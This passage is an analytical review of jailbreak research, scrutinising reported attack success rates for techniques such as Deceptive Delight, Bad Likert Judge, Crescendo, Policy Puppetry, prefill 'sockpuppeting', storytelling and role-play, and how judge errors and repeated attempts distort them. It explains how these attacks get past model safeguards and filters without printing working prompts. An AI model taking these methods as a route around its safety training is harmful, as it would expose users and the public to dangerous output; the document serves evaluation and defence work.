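A report that an attack worked does not show how often it works. If an attack succeeds on one attempt in ten, a tester who tries it 20 times has an 88% chance of at least one success and can then truthfully report that it works. If Microsoft instead made a single attempt in each of the eight areas it lists, and a model complied every time, the success rate on similar requests would probably be above 69%, since an attack with a lower rate would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding eight times in a row. The phrase "complied fully" suggests something closer to the second case,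 but Microsoft gives no counts to confirm it.

### DeepSeek

In January 2025 Unit 42 tried its own Deceptive Delight and Bad Likert Judge techniques, along with Crescendo, on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and all three worked. *Recent Jailbreaks Demonstrate Emerging Threat to DeepSeek* describes seven scenarios. The researchers used Bad Likert Judge to get spying software, data-theft tools and phishing emails; Crescendo to get instructions for an incendiary device and an illegal drug; and Deceptive Delight to get two kinds of attack code.

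Unit 42 reports "high bypass/jailbreak rates" but does not give the rates or the number of attempts. It tested each technique on different tasks, so the results cannot show which one worked best. As a baseline, it shows one plain request for a phishing email, which the model refused.

The researchers also seem to have had no fixed point for recording a failure. The model's first answer to Bad Likert Judge was a general overview without usable detail, which would probably have scored 2 out of 3 in Unit 42's earlier test and counted as a failure. Unit 42 reasoned that a vague first answer did not prove that the jailbreak had failed, and sent more prompts until the model produced code. This is a fair way to test whether a model can be broken, since a real attacker would also keep trying, but it is a poor way to measure a success rate because a tester with no limit on prompts never has to record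 a failure.

The test covered one publicly downloadable distilled model, meaning a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one. Unit 42 did not test DeepSeek's own website, but says it has no reason to believe that the versions there would respond differently. That assumption is surprising because a website can run a larger model and add content filters, and Unit 42's next study began from the hypothesis that public products would have protections beyond those of their models.

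### Seventeen public chatbots

Unit 42's *Investigating LLM Jailbreaking of Popular Generative AI Web Products*, from February 2025, comes closest to measuring what an ordinary user could have done. The researchers took 17 text and chatbot products from a top-50 list by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and tested each one through its public website with its default model, so any filters the products had were in place. The study reports success rates, but Unit 42 again withheld the products' names.

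The researchers had eight goals. Five were kinds of harmful content (self-harm, malware, hate, indiscriminate weapons and criminal activity), and three were leaks of a system prompt, training data or personal data. They tried eight techniques, six of which used a single message and two of which, Crescendo and Bad Likert Judge, used several. Each technique had five prompts for each goal, and the researchers ran each prompt five times:

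17 products × 8 goals × 8 techniques × 25 attempts = 27,200 attempts.

Unit 42's researchers made the attempts and checked the answers by hand because the websites were hard to test automatically. Human checking avoids the errors of a language-model judge, but Unit 42 does not say how many people checked the answers or how often they agreed.

Unit 42 found that every product was vulnerable in some way. This finding is weaker than it sounds because Unit 42 counted a product as vulnerable to a goal if any attempt succeeded. With 150 single-message attempts per goal, a product that failed independently on 2% of them would have a 95% chance of failing at least once. The success rates are more useful, although Unit 42 pools them across all 17 products.

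For harmful content, Bad Likert Judge succeeded 45.9% of the time and Crescendo 43.2%. The gap is less than two standard errors even if all attempts were independent, so the two techniques may have worked equally well, although Unit 42 calls Bad Likert Judge's rate slightly higher. Deceptive Delight was not in the study.

Unit 42 also concludes that multi-turn attacks are generally more effective than single-message ones at producing harmful content. The average success rates seem to support this, at 39.5% to 54.6% for multi-turn attacks and 20.7% to 28.3% for single-message attacks, depending on the goal. But the most effective technique, storytelling, used a single message. It puts the request inside a piece of fiction, and it succeeded 52.1% to 73.9% of the time, compared with 48.5% to 69.9% for role-play.

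The single-message average is low because it includes some very weak techniques. One of the six is mainly a way to extract training data and never produced harmful content. Another, DAN ("do anything now"), is an old and well-known jailbreak that succeeded less than 10% of the time. Unit 42 acknowledges the problem, explaining that it picked the two most effective multi-turn techniques but tested a wider range of single-message ones. A fairer comparison would use the best technique of each type. On malware, storytelling succeeded 73.9% of the time, compared with 56.7% for Bad Likert Judge.

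Leaks were much rarer. Bad Likert Judge extracted a system prompt from these products in 0.5% of attempts, or about 2 out of 425, although its leakage rate on one of the laboratory models was 100%.

In the training-data tests, the average over 17 products hides a much higher success rate on one of them. The only technique that worked succeeded in 2.4% of attempts, or about 10 of 425. Unit 42 found this weakness in only one product, so roughly 10 of the 25 attempts on that product must have succeeded, and the relevant rate for its users was about 40%.

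### How the products compare with the laboratory tests

Bad Likert Judge is the only technique for which Unit 42 has published success rates from both laboratory tests and tests on public products. It succeeded 45.9% of the time on public products, compared with laboratory averages of about 75% with the filters off and probably about 8% with every filter at its strongest setting.

The rate may have been so much higher than 8% because the products had weaker filters than the strongest laboratory settings. But the products also ran different models, the mix of harmful topics was different, and people rather than a program judged the answers. Any of these differences could have raised or lowered the rate. Even so, the result is a good reason not to treat 8% as typical of chatbots at the time.

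The study tested eight techniques but no plain requests, so it is unclear how many of the products would have answered some of the questions without a jailbreak. If they answered 12% of plain requests, the average baseline in the laboratory, Bad Likert Judge added about 34 percentage points. A product with permissive rules might have answered far more plain requests than that.

These rates describe the products as of 10 November 2024, about seven weeks before Unit 42 published Bad Likert Judge, so developers had no public description of the technique to train against. Crescendo had been public for seven months by then and did almost as well, so publication alone does not seem to have stopped it. DAN did much worse, which Unit 42 attributes to better safety training against known attacks. Companies often replace the models behind their chatbots, so none of these figures should be read as a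 current rate.

### Filters on three cloud platforms

In its 2025 comparison of three cloud platforms at their strictest settings, Unit 42 measured how many of 123 jailbreak prompts each platform's input filter stopped before they reached the model.

The last column of the table is calculated from Unit 42's rates, assuming for illustration that one message in 1,000 is a jailbreak.

| Platform | Jailbreaks blocked at input | Harmless prompts blocked at input | Harmless messages blocked for each jailbreak caught |
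|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 of 123 (53%) | 0.1% | 2 |
| 2 | 112 of 123 (91%) | 0.6% | 7 |
| 3 | 114 of 123 (93%) | 13.1% | 141 |

Platform 3 caught only two more jailbreaks than Platform 2 but blocked 125 more harmless prompts, a trade few operators would accept. Platform 1 is harder to assess because its published figures do not add up. Unit 42 counts 65 of 123 jailbreaks as blocked and 51 as missed, which leaves seven unaccounted for, so the detection rate could be anywhere from 53% to 59%.

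The false-alarm rates also depend on the harmless prompts that Unit 42 chose, which came from four collections covering photography, general knowledge, mathematics and Python code. Most of Platform 3's mistakes were on mathematics prompts, so a company whose customers never ask about mathematics would probably see fewer false alarms.

Of the 71 jailbreaks that the three input filters missed between them, 59 used role-play, which also worked well against the 17 public products. The comparison tested only single-message jailbreaks, so it did not measure detection rates for multi-turn techniques such as Crescendo, Deceptive Delight and Bad Likert Judge.

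### Policy Puppetry and sockpuppeting

HiddenLayer returned to pass-or-fail demonstrations, on a larger scale, with its April 2025 claim about Policy Puppetry. Futurism's *Enriching Uranium With Dr. Cuddy* names Gemini 2.5, Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o among the models affected, but neither Futurism nor SecurityWeek gives a success rate.

SecurityWeek's headline also slightly overstated HiddenLayer's claim, referring to "all major" models when the HiddenLayer statement quoted in the article says "almost all". Some models needed minor adjustments to the prompt, so "universal" describes the general approach better than any single prompt. If HiddenLayer adjusted the prompt until it worked, the demonstration has the same limit as the DeepSeek one. It is still strong evidence that many developers' models shared the weakness in early 2025.

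Trend Micro's test of sockpuppeting, published in April 2026, is unusual in naming the models tested and giving the number of successes and attempts. The attack requires a service that lets the caller write the opening of the model's reply, a feature meant for developers who want answers in a fixed format. Trend Micro reports 420 attempts on each model, using 14 versions of the technique to ask for malicious code or a system prompt.

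Seven models accepted requests containing a reply that someone else had begun, and the attack succeeded at least twice on each. The success rate was highest on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 15.7% (66 of 420), followed by Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet at 8.3%. It was 1.4% on GPT-4o and 0.5% (2 of 420) on GPT-4o-mini. Three other models had a rate of 0% because the service rejected the request before it reached the model, so those results don't measure the models' safety training. GPT-4o might also have scored 0% through OpenAI's own service, which blocks such requests, but Trend Micro tested it through Microsoft's Azure, which accepted them.

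Averaging over 14 versions understates how well the technique would work for an attacker who knew which version to use. Both successes on GPT-4o-mini came from the same version. If the 420 attempts were split equally among the versions, that version succeeded in 2 of 30, or about 7%. In earlier research that Do cites, the attack succeeded up to 95% of the time on a small open model.

On the other hand, some of the successes were not very harmful. The two samples of malicious code that Do prints only make a browser show a pop-up message, which is a standard way to demonstrate a website flaw. They show that the model complied, but an attacker would gain almost nothing from them. (The report has some loose ends, too. It gives the number of models as 11 but lists results for 10, and 14 versions with 30 prompts for each of two goals should make 840 attempts.)

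Independent research supports the existence of the underlying weakness. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026), Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine tested more than 20 ways of supplying the start of a model's reply and found that the approach worked consistently on models anyone can download.

### Automated testing in 2026

In March 2026 Unit 42 returned to unnamed models with an automated test. *Open, Closed and Broken* describes a program that repeatedly makes random changes to the wording of a harmful question. The researchers started with questions about making four kinds of weapon and generated 100 altered versions of each. They sent these to one closed model, two open models and an open content filter, all released in 2024 or 2025. The table gives the share that succeeded.

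| Target | Bomb | Napalm | Ordnance | Torpedo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model | 5% | 16% | 8% | 90% |
| Open model 1 | 1% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| Open model 2 | 20% | 63% | 24% | 75% |
| Content filter | 98% | 99% | 97% | 98% |

Adding a fourth word to the test raised the average attack success rate against the closed model from about 10% to 30%. Unit 42 reasonably concludes that a test on a single topic cannot show how robust a model is, and notes that the closed model was not clearly safer than the open ones.

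The 90% for "torpedo" may be less of a failure than it appears. An answer counted as a success if it contained information about the weapon's ingredients, and an encyclopedia article on torpedoes would contain some. The model may have treated the question as one about naval history. Unit 42 reports no baseline, so readers can't tell how often the models would have answered the original questions.

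The content filter's results are also hard to interpret. An attack succeeded if the filter labelled the altered question harmless. Unit 42 says the changes preserved the meaning, but the program could delete words at random, so some altered questions may no longer have been harmful. With the other models, the researchers could tell from the answer whether the question still made sense to the model, but a filter gives no answer. The reported failure rate of 97% to 99% may therefore be too high, though it seems unlikely that nearly all the questions had become harmless.

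Unit 42's main argument is that an attack that rarely succeeds can still work if it is repeated enough times. An attack that succeeds 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts, and a program can easily make 100 attempts. The argument holds for a model that an attacker runs privately, but a public service can limit requests or close the account of someone who keeps sending harmful ones. Unit 42 says it did not test complete applications with such protections.

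Because the models were anonymous, readers could not tell whose products the results described. Some coverage named companies anyway. Techzine's *AI chatbots can still tell you how to make a bomb* notes that the study names no models, but then draws a conclusion about training data at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Those companies had no specific result to check or dispute.

### Models of 2026

No independent group appears to have published a test of Deceptive Delight or Bad Likert Judge on models released in 2026. The rates from 2024 were measured on older models, so it is unknown how well either technique works on current ones.

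The nearest comparison comes from Cisco, another security firm. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 named closed models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, without the filters that a finished product might add. Success rates for multi-turn attacks ranged from 7.89% on Amazon's Nova 2 Lite to 88.30% on a version of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast. Of the five families of attack, Crescendo-style attacks had the lowest average success rate, at 20.04%, and role-play had the highest, at 29.89%.

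Crescendo's success rate on the 17 public products in 2024 was 43.2%, about twice its average in Conley and Chang's tests of 15 models. This difference doesn't show that models have become harder to jailbreak this way, because the two studies used different prompts, models and definitions of success. The choice of models matters especially. Within every family of attack, Conley and Chang found a gap of at least 79 percentage points between the most and least vulnerable models, so a different selection of 15 could easily have doubled or halved the average.

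Their results also count against any general rule that multi-turn attacks are stronger. In an earlier Cisco study of eight open models, *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025), multi-turn attacks succeeded two to ten times as often as single messages. The gap was sometimes as large on the closed models, but single messages succeeded more often than multi-turn attacks on all three of Amazon's models. Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn attack success rate of the 15 but failed on about 34% of single messages.

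Naming the models helps little if the test is very small. *ADVERSA* (2026) reports a 40% jailbreak rate for Claude Opus 4.6, the highest of its three models, but that is two conversations out of five. The 95% interval runs from about 5% to 85%, which includes the 16.20% that Conley and Chang measured on several hundred attacks. The other two models each failed in one of five conversations, so the highest and lowest rates differ by a single conversation.

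Customers may not be able to tell which test result applies to them from a model's name alone. Conley and Chang tested Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode off and then on, and the success rate of multi-turn attacks fell from 88.30% to 43.47%.

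## How far attack success rates can be trusted

Every security firm that publishes an attack success rate chooses its own harmful requests, number of attempts and judge. In 2026, several research groups found that these choices can move the same attack from the top of a ranking to the bottom.

### Three judges

Nguyen and colleagues ran eight published attacks on three small open models (Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen3), using the same 50 harmful requests each time. They scored the replies in three ways. Keyword matching counted a reply as a success if it contained no refusal phrase from a set list. A classifier trained on human preferences gave each reply a risk score. A larger Qwen3 model followed the instructions of StrongREJECT, a published scoring method that gives refusals zero and rates other replies on how specific and convincing they are.

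One of the attacks exploits weaker safety training in languages with little written text, such as Zulu. Across 150 combinations of request and model, it succeeded 144 times under keyword matching (96.0%), 94 times under the classifier (62.7%) and 4 times under the Qwen3 judge (2.7%). It ranked first of the eight attacks on the first two measures and last on the third. When the researchers read 50 replies from Vicuna, 31 only translated the request back into English. Keyword matching counts these replies as successes because they contain no refusal, even though they give an attacker nothing useful.

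An attack that wraps the request in science fiction scored 0% under the classifier and 37.3% under the Qwen3 judge, whereas the translation attack scored higher under the classifier. Neither judge was consistently stricter, so no fixed discount converts one judge's success rate into another's.

Nguyen and colleagues ran the full experiment only once and did not check the Qwen3 judge against independent human labels. Qwen3 also helped write or select the prompts for two of the attacks, including the one it then ranked first. The results show how much judges can disagree, but not which judge is generally right. Both of Unit 42's judges checked for detail as well as harmful content, so they should have avoided the crudest errors of keyword matching.

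### The number of attempts

Nguyen and colleagues also changed how many replies two of the attacks could get from Vicuna, while keeping the Qwen3 judge. In the main test, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 64% of requests with up to 25 replies, while the science-fiction attack succeeded on 32% with one reply. With at most five replies each, the science-fiction attack's success rate rose to 66% and the rewriting attack's fell to 16%. The new limit also cut the rewriting attack from five starting points to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

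*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in an earlier paper that claimed an 89% success rate for its own method and 31% for a rival. The earlier paper generated 392 replies to each request with its own method and counted a success if any one of them was harmful, but it gave the rival only one reply. If each reply had just a 1% chance of being harmful, 392 independent replies would include at least one harmful reply about 98% of the time.

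The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, then tried repetition without a jailbreak. They sent 160 plain requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, on a setting that makes its replies more random, and at least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests. In an earlier evaluation of 17 jailbreaks on the same model, with about 50 attempts per request, the best jailbreak reached 88% and most of the others were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but many of those jailbreaks may have been no better than repeating the plain request.

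Repetition also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a judge wrongly counts 1% of failed replies as successes. With 50 replies to each request, the measured success rate would be about 39.5% even if every attack failed. Unit 42 avoided this problem for Deceptive Delight by averaging over repeated runs instead of counting the best one.

### What makes two rates comparable

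Chouldechova and colleagues compare attack success rates to survival rates in medical trials. A trial cannot show that a new drug is better by comparing two-year survival on that drug with three-year survival on the old one, however many patients it enrols. A success rate likewise estimates a probability that depends on the kind of request, the number of attempts and the definition of success. Two rates are comparable only if they estimate the same kind of probability and both tests measure it accurately.

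An accurate test needs requests that are actually harmful. The 160 requests came from a published collection, and one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. In the evaluation that introduced the collection, models answered 31% to 52% of the requests without any jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten requests about political activities and found only one whose answer would clearly break OpenAI's rules. Seven were borderline and two were harmless. Unit 42's requests seem to have been harmful enough in both of its main tests, since most of the models refused nearly all of them when asked directly.

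The judge's errors also have to be similar in both tests. The reported rate depends on two properties of the judge. Its recall is the share of real successes that it finds, and its false-positive rate is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. On average,

reported rate = recall × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two models that an attack actually breaks 50% of the time. A judge that is 80% accurate on both models puts the success rate at 46% for one and 60% for the other. These figures imply that the judge has a recall of 76% and a false-positive rate of 16% on the first model, compared with 90% and 30% on the second. The 14-point gap comes entirely from the judge's errors, and reporting only its overall accuracy would hide the cause.

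Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study whose judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe responses for a harmful one, a mistake that was rare with other models. They also argue that attacks which confuse a model with strings of nonsense may produce more replies that sound harmful but are empty, and so more false positives.

Their argument applies to comparisons of rates. A tester who only wants to show that a model can fail needs one real example.

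### How often judges are wrong

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) provides the most pessimistic evidence. It compared four established judges with human labels on 6,642 replies from four open models, which were given plain requests and four kinds of attack. On a subset split evenly between harmful and harmless replies, where guessing would be right half the time, most of the judges were right between 51% and 59% of the time. Combining the judges did not solve the problem, because on some requests nearly all of them gave the same wrong answer.

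False positives inflated the reported success rates of some attacks more than others. Best-of-N makes random changes to a request, up to 10,000 times in this study, and keeps the reply most likely to count as harmful. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false positives.

However, this test was unusually hard for the judges because people labelled only replies that another automated judge had already marked as harmful. This left out the plain refusals that judges usually recognise. The near-chance accuracy therefore applies to these difficult replies, not to all the replies in a typical jailbreak test.

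The published counts and percentages also conflict. The study reports 1,437 harmful replies and 5,205 harmless ones but gives their shares as 78% and 22%, which is the wrong way round. The counts are probably correct, because the study also reports that the number of replies falls as the human harm score rises. If so, only 22% of the replies that the first judge marked as harmful were actually harmful.

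*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* tested six judges on two collections of human-labelled replies. The best was JADES, which splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the reply on each. It matched the human labels on 92.3% of one collection and 95.2% of the other. The classifier from HarmBench, a public benchmark, matched them on 88.3% of the first collection. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the same classifier was only 45% accurate on one model's replies to plain requests and 58% accurate on another's. A judge's accuracy on one set of replies may therefore not hold for a different set.

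High accuracy can also hide many false successes. On the second collection, which contained no refusals, the judging method from JailbreakBench was 85.5% accurate, but only 64.7% of the replies it counted as successes were real ones. (This is the method that Unit 42 cited in support of its judge for Deceptive Delight, though here it ran on a different underlying model.)

The published percentages are enough to reconstruct the counts. People marked 73 of the collection's 330 replies as successes. The judge marked 85, of which 55 were right and 30 wrong, and it missed 18. Its reported rate was therefore 25.8%, against a true rate of 22.1%. The two rates were fairly close, even though the judge was wrong about 48 replies, because the false successes and the missed ones largely cancelled out.

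### Correcting Unit 42's 75%

Unit 42 reported a success rate of about 75% for Bad Likert Judge, and it published figures that can be used to try to correct that rate for the evaluator's errors. On replies that Unit 42's researchers had scored by hand, the evaluator had a precision of 0.85, a recall of 0.83 and an accuracy of 0.85.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision, the share of its reported successes that are real. For Bad Likert Judge this gives

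0.75 × 0.85 ≈ 0.64, or 64%.

The formula from Chouldechova and colleagues corrects for missed successes as well, but it needs a false-positive rate, which has to be worked out from the other three figures. Suppose the hand-scored set had 1,000 replies. The three figures are consistent only if about 474 of them were real successes. The judge found 83% of those, or 393. With a precision of 0.85, it must also have counted 69 of the 526 failures as successes, a false-positive rate of about 13%. Rearranging the formula then gives

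true rate = (reported rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)
= (0.75 − 0.13) / (0.83 − 0.13) ≈ 0.89, or 89%.

One method lowers the rate by 11 points and the other raises it by 14. They differ partly because multiplying by precision removes false successes but does not add back the real ones the judge missed. Dividing the 64% by the recall of 0.83 adds them back and gives 77%.

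The remaining 12 points arise because precision depends on the share of replies that are harmful. About 47% of the hand-scored replies were real successes. If 89% of the attacks really succeeded, the judge would have far fewer failures to misclassify as successes, and its precision would be about 98% instead of 85%. Multiplying by 0.85 would then remove too much. Multiplying by precision also overcorrects in the JailbreakBench example, where it lowers the reported 25.8% to 16.7%, further from the true 22.1% than the uncorrected rate.

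The formula that corrects for both errors is the better method, but only if the judge's error rates were the same on the attacked models' replies as on the hand-scored set. Unit 42's results suggest they were not. At a false-positive rate of 13%, the judge should have counted about 13% of plain refusals as successes, but the baseline was 0% for Model 1 and averaged 2.6% across Models 1 to 5. The judge evidently misjudged very few plain refusals, so most of its false positives on the hand-scored set probably came from replies that were harder to classify. Bad Likert Judge is likely to produce many such replies, because it hides the request inside a grading task.

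The recall figure does not fit either. A judge that finds 83% of real successes cannot report a rate above 83% on average, even if every reply is harmful. Unit 42 reports 87.6% for Model 6, which the formula would turn into an impossible 107%. (If the hand-scored set was small, the recall may simply be imprecise.)

The result depends heavily on the judge's false-positive rate on disguised replies, which nobody has measured. If recall stayed at 83% but the judge counted half of the failed attacks as successes, the true success rate would be 76%. If it counted 70% of them as successes, the true rate would be 38%. The judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* did about that badly on difficult replies, so this possibility is hard to dismiss. Neither 64% nor 89% can safely replace the reported 75%.

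Unit 42 could estimate the true success rate to within about 5 points by having people score a random sample of 300 replies from the attack itself. The margin would be somewhat wider if replies on the same topic tend to succeed or fail together. For Deceptive Delight, Unit 42 gives no error rates for its judge, so readers can't correct the reported rate even roughly.

### Does a success give an attacker usable help?

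Even a judge that always agreed with human raters might count replies as successful attacks when they are useless to an attacker. *A Coin Flip for Safety* labels replies by whether the model complied, so it counts malicious code as harmful even if the code would not run. Unit 42's quality score for Deceptive Delight also ignored accuracy.

How far a success rate can be trusted depends on the type of harm. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a harassing message can do harm as soon as someone sends it, while instructions for a harmful activity may have to be correct and practical. Unit 42's averages combine both types. A 90% success rate for hate speech probably means roughly what it appears to mean, but the same rate for malware could include a lot of broken code.

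Earlier research found that complicated jailbreaks can make a model worse at the task itself, an effect known as the jailbreak tax. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested whether this still holds for stronger models. They applied 28 jailbreaks to five of the company's Claude models and gave them multiple-choice science questions, mostly in biology. They tried ten ways of asking for each answer and kept the best result, as a determined attacker might.

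Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its normal score on average under the jailbreaks. Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% when allowed maximum reasoning. Most of the jailbreaks used ciphers, which weaker models often failed to decode. Jailbreaks without ciphers, such as role-play, reduced scores much less, generally by under 10% for Sonnet 4 and stronger models. Deceptive Delight and Bad Likert Judge use ordinary language, so they are more comparable to the jailbreaks without ciphers.

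This weakens the argument that a jailbroken model's answers are too poor to be dangerous, at least for the strongest models. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on that argument when they assess safety. But Unit 42's main tests date from 2024 and predate even Haiku 4.5, so the models it jailbroke may have lost more of their ability in the process.

A multiple-choice test is also easier than most tasks an attacker would want done. The jailbreaks reduced performance more on questions that needed reasoning than on those that needed only recall. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, which requires the model to work through several steps, some of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by an average of 40%. Writing working malware is probably more like that task than like answering a multiple-choice question. The study also did not measure how often the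 jailbreaks got a model to comply, so it cannot show whether a reported success rate is too high. It suggests only that when a strong model complies, its answer may be nearly as good as usual.

### Can other researchers reproduce the rates?

In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used AI coding agents to turn 30 attacks from research papers into working programs. The agents could consult the original code for 22 of the attacks but had only the paper for the other eight. The researchers then ran each attack, matching the original conditions as closely as possible by using the same model and, where feasible, the same judge.

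The new success rates differed from the published ones by 5.7 percentage points on average, but the differences mostly cancelled out, so the new average was only 0.26 points higher. The largest shortfall was 16 points and the largest excess was 20. The agents got a second try when an attack fell more than 10 points short, but not when it came out too high. Based on the published figures, these second tries raised the average by roughly two points, so without them the new average would have been slightly lower than the original.

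Most of the published rates were not flukes, and a gap of 5.7 points is small compared with the effect of changing the judge. But repeating a test with the same kind of judge also repeats the judge's mistakes, so a matching rate does not show that the original successes were real.

For five of the attacks, Fang and colleagues compared programs written from the paper alone with programs written from the paper and the original code. The average success rate was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it. The papers had reported 77.0%. For one attack, having the code made a difference of 48.6 points. The researchers chose these five partly because the attacks had shown some of the largest gains over the published rates, so a typical difference is probably smaller. Even so, two competent teams could build the same attack from the same description and get quite different results.

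Fang and colleagues also ran all 30 attacks on ten models with a single judge. One attack's success rate ranged from 0% on one model to 100% on another. Because the choice of model can matter this much, Unit 42's results are much harder to check without the names of the models it tested. An outside team that got a different success rate could not tell whether its program or its choice of models caused the difference.

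### Why 64.6% and 75% do not rank the two techniques

Bad Likert Judge's average success rate is about 11 points higher than Deceptive Delight's. That difference is smaller than the 14-point gap that judge errors alone produced in the example from Chouldechova and colleagues. Unit 42 also scored the two techniques on different scales. It counted a Deceptive Delight attempt as a success if it received at least a middling score, but apparently required the top score for Bad Likert Judge. With a stricter threshold, Deceptive Delight's rate would probably have been lower and the gap wider.

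The choice of models could also account for the 11-point gap between the average success rates of Bad Likert Judge and Deceptive Delight. Bad Likert Judge's success rate ranged from about 37% to 88% across the six models it was tested on. If those were a random sample of models, its average would have a standard error of about 8 points. The gap is less than 1.5 standard errors, even before allowing for uncertainty in Deceptive Delight's average.

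Comparing increases over the baseline is somewhat fairer, because it accounts for models that already answered plain requests. The gap then shrinks to less than 5 points, and the order reverses if the average for Bad Likert Judge includes system-prompt leakage.

Unit 42 would have to test Deceptive Delight and Bad Likert Judge on the same models and topics, allow the same number of messages, and have people check a sample of the replies to each before it could rank them. It came close in January 2025, when it used both on the same DeepSeek model, but it used them for different tasks and published no success rates.

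## What was new in the techniques

A jailbreak can be new because it exploits a previously undescribed weakness, exploits a known weakness in a new form, or needs fewer resources or works more reliably than earlier attacks. Unit 42 calls Bad Likert Judge "novel" in the title of its article but doesn't say which of these it means. Model developers may need a new kind of safety training to address a new weakness, but only more training examples to address a new form of one they already know about.

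### Multi-turn attacks before Deceptive Delight

Researchers were spreading attacks over several messages by 2023. *Multi-Turn Context Jailbreak Attack on Large Language Models From First Principles* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 paper that used a conversation to extract personal information. *Leveraging the Context through Multi-Round Interactions for Jailbreaking Attacks* (February 2024) introduced the Contextual Interaction Attack, which asks a series of preliminary questions and uses the model's answers to make the harmful request look like part of a safe conversation.

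Crescendo, which followed in April, exploits much the same weakness. Russinovich and colleagues present it as "a new class of multi-turn jailbreaks", but they also cite the earlier Contextual Interaction Attack and explain that it generates all its messages at once, while Crescendo adapts each message to the model's last reply.

There is also some evidence that it worked better. In a revised version of their paper, Russinovich and colleagues report that an automated Crescendo beat four other attacks, including the Contextual Interaction Attack, by 29% to 61% on GPT-4 and by 49% to 71% on Gemini Pro. (Such rankings can reverse when the number of attempts changes, as Nguyen and colleagues found.)

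One of the four was many-shot jailbreaking, which Anthropic researchers described in 2024. It fills a single long message with more than 100 invented exchanges in which a model complies with harmful requests, and the target model tends to continue the pattern. Like the multi-turn attacks, it uses earlier text to make the model more likely to comply.

Sun and colleagues published their own technique, the Context Fusion Attack, in August 2024. It builds a scenario around the harmful request so that the final message looks less harmful than the plain request would. They describe the idea with a simple model of refusal. Let V be the harmfulness of a text and τ the threshold above which the model refuses. For a harmful request T, an earlier conversation H and a final message p, the attack needs

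V(p) < τ < V(T), while V(H + p) ≈ V(T).

The final message is harmless enough to pass, although the conversation as a whole is about as harmful as the plain request. This can work only if the decision to refuse depends mainly on the final message. That is true of a filter that checks one message at a time, as Microsoft's did before Crescendo, but less obviously true of a model, which reads the whole conversation before each reply. Sun and colleagues also suggest, as an intuition, that the threshold for refusal is higher in conversations because safety training includes few long ones.

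The best evidence that conversations could defeat existing defences also dates from August 2024, two months before Deceptive Delight and four before Bad Likert Judge. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) had experienced testers use a chat interface to attack four defences, all built on a small Llama 3 model, on 240 harmful tasks from HarmBench. Up to three testers could try each task, with up to 30 minutes each, and both people and a language model checked the successes.

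The testers succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences that automated, single-message attacks had reportedly beaten less than 10% of the time. They succeeded 70.4% of the time against one defence, CYGNET, whose developers had reported a 0% success rate for every earlier attack.

This comparison changed two things at once, replacing programs with people and single messages with conversations. About 92% of the successful attempts on these tasks took more than one message, which suggests the conversation mattered, but Li and colleagues did not limit the same testers to one message to check. They also advise caution in comparing the human and automated rates.

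Their testers classified each attack using a list of tactics developed through dozens of commercial projects. One tactic depends entirely on coaxing the model over several messages, so professional testers evidently knew about this weakness before Unit 42 published either of its techniques.

### Deceptive Delight

Hiding a harmful request among harmless ones was not new either. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025), which groups jailbreaks by how they work, traces "distractor" attacks to the 2023 paper by Wei and colleagues. These attacks combine harmless and deceptive objectives to mislead the model, and Deceptive Delight fits that description closely. Unit 42 discusses Crescendo and the Context Fusion Attack as related work, but not this older type of attack.

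Deceptive Delight's form seems to be new because it combines distraction with a short conversation. Unit 42 claims that it is much simpler than other multi-turn attacks and reaches the same goal in "significantly fewer" turns. The claim of simplicity is plausible, since the Context Fusion Attack has three stages and the automated version of Crescendo needs a second language model to write its messages.

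It is harder to judge how many messages Deceptive Delight, which takes two or three, saves compared with Crescendo. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025), an automated Crescendo could use up to ten messages and ten retries. That limit doesn't show how many messages it typically needed, and one of the successful conversations studied took only four. Russinovich and colleagues also cite a collection of two-message jailbreaks, so even Deceptive Delight's short conversation may have had a precedent.

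Unit 42 compared Deceptive Delight only with plain requests, so it cannot show that the technique does as well as Crescendo with fewer messages. Sun and colleagues, by contrast, compared their attack with earlier multi-turn attacks on six models. A fair test of Unit 42's claim would give each technique the same total number of messages, including retries.

### Bad Likert Judge

Bad Likert Judge combines two familiar ideas, the indirect request and the use of a language model as a judge. Giarrusso and colleagues describe several kinds of indirect request. In one, the attacker asks for code or another technical product that serves the harmful purpose. In another, the attacker hides harmful content in an ordinary task such as summarising or rephrasing. They cite a paper by Rao and colleagues, which first appeared in May 2023, for both.

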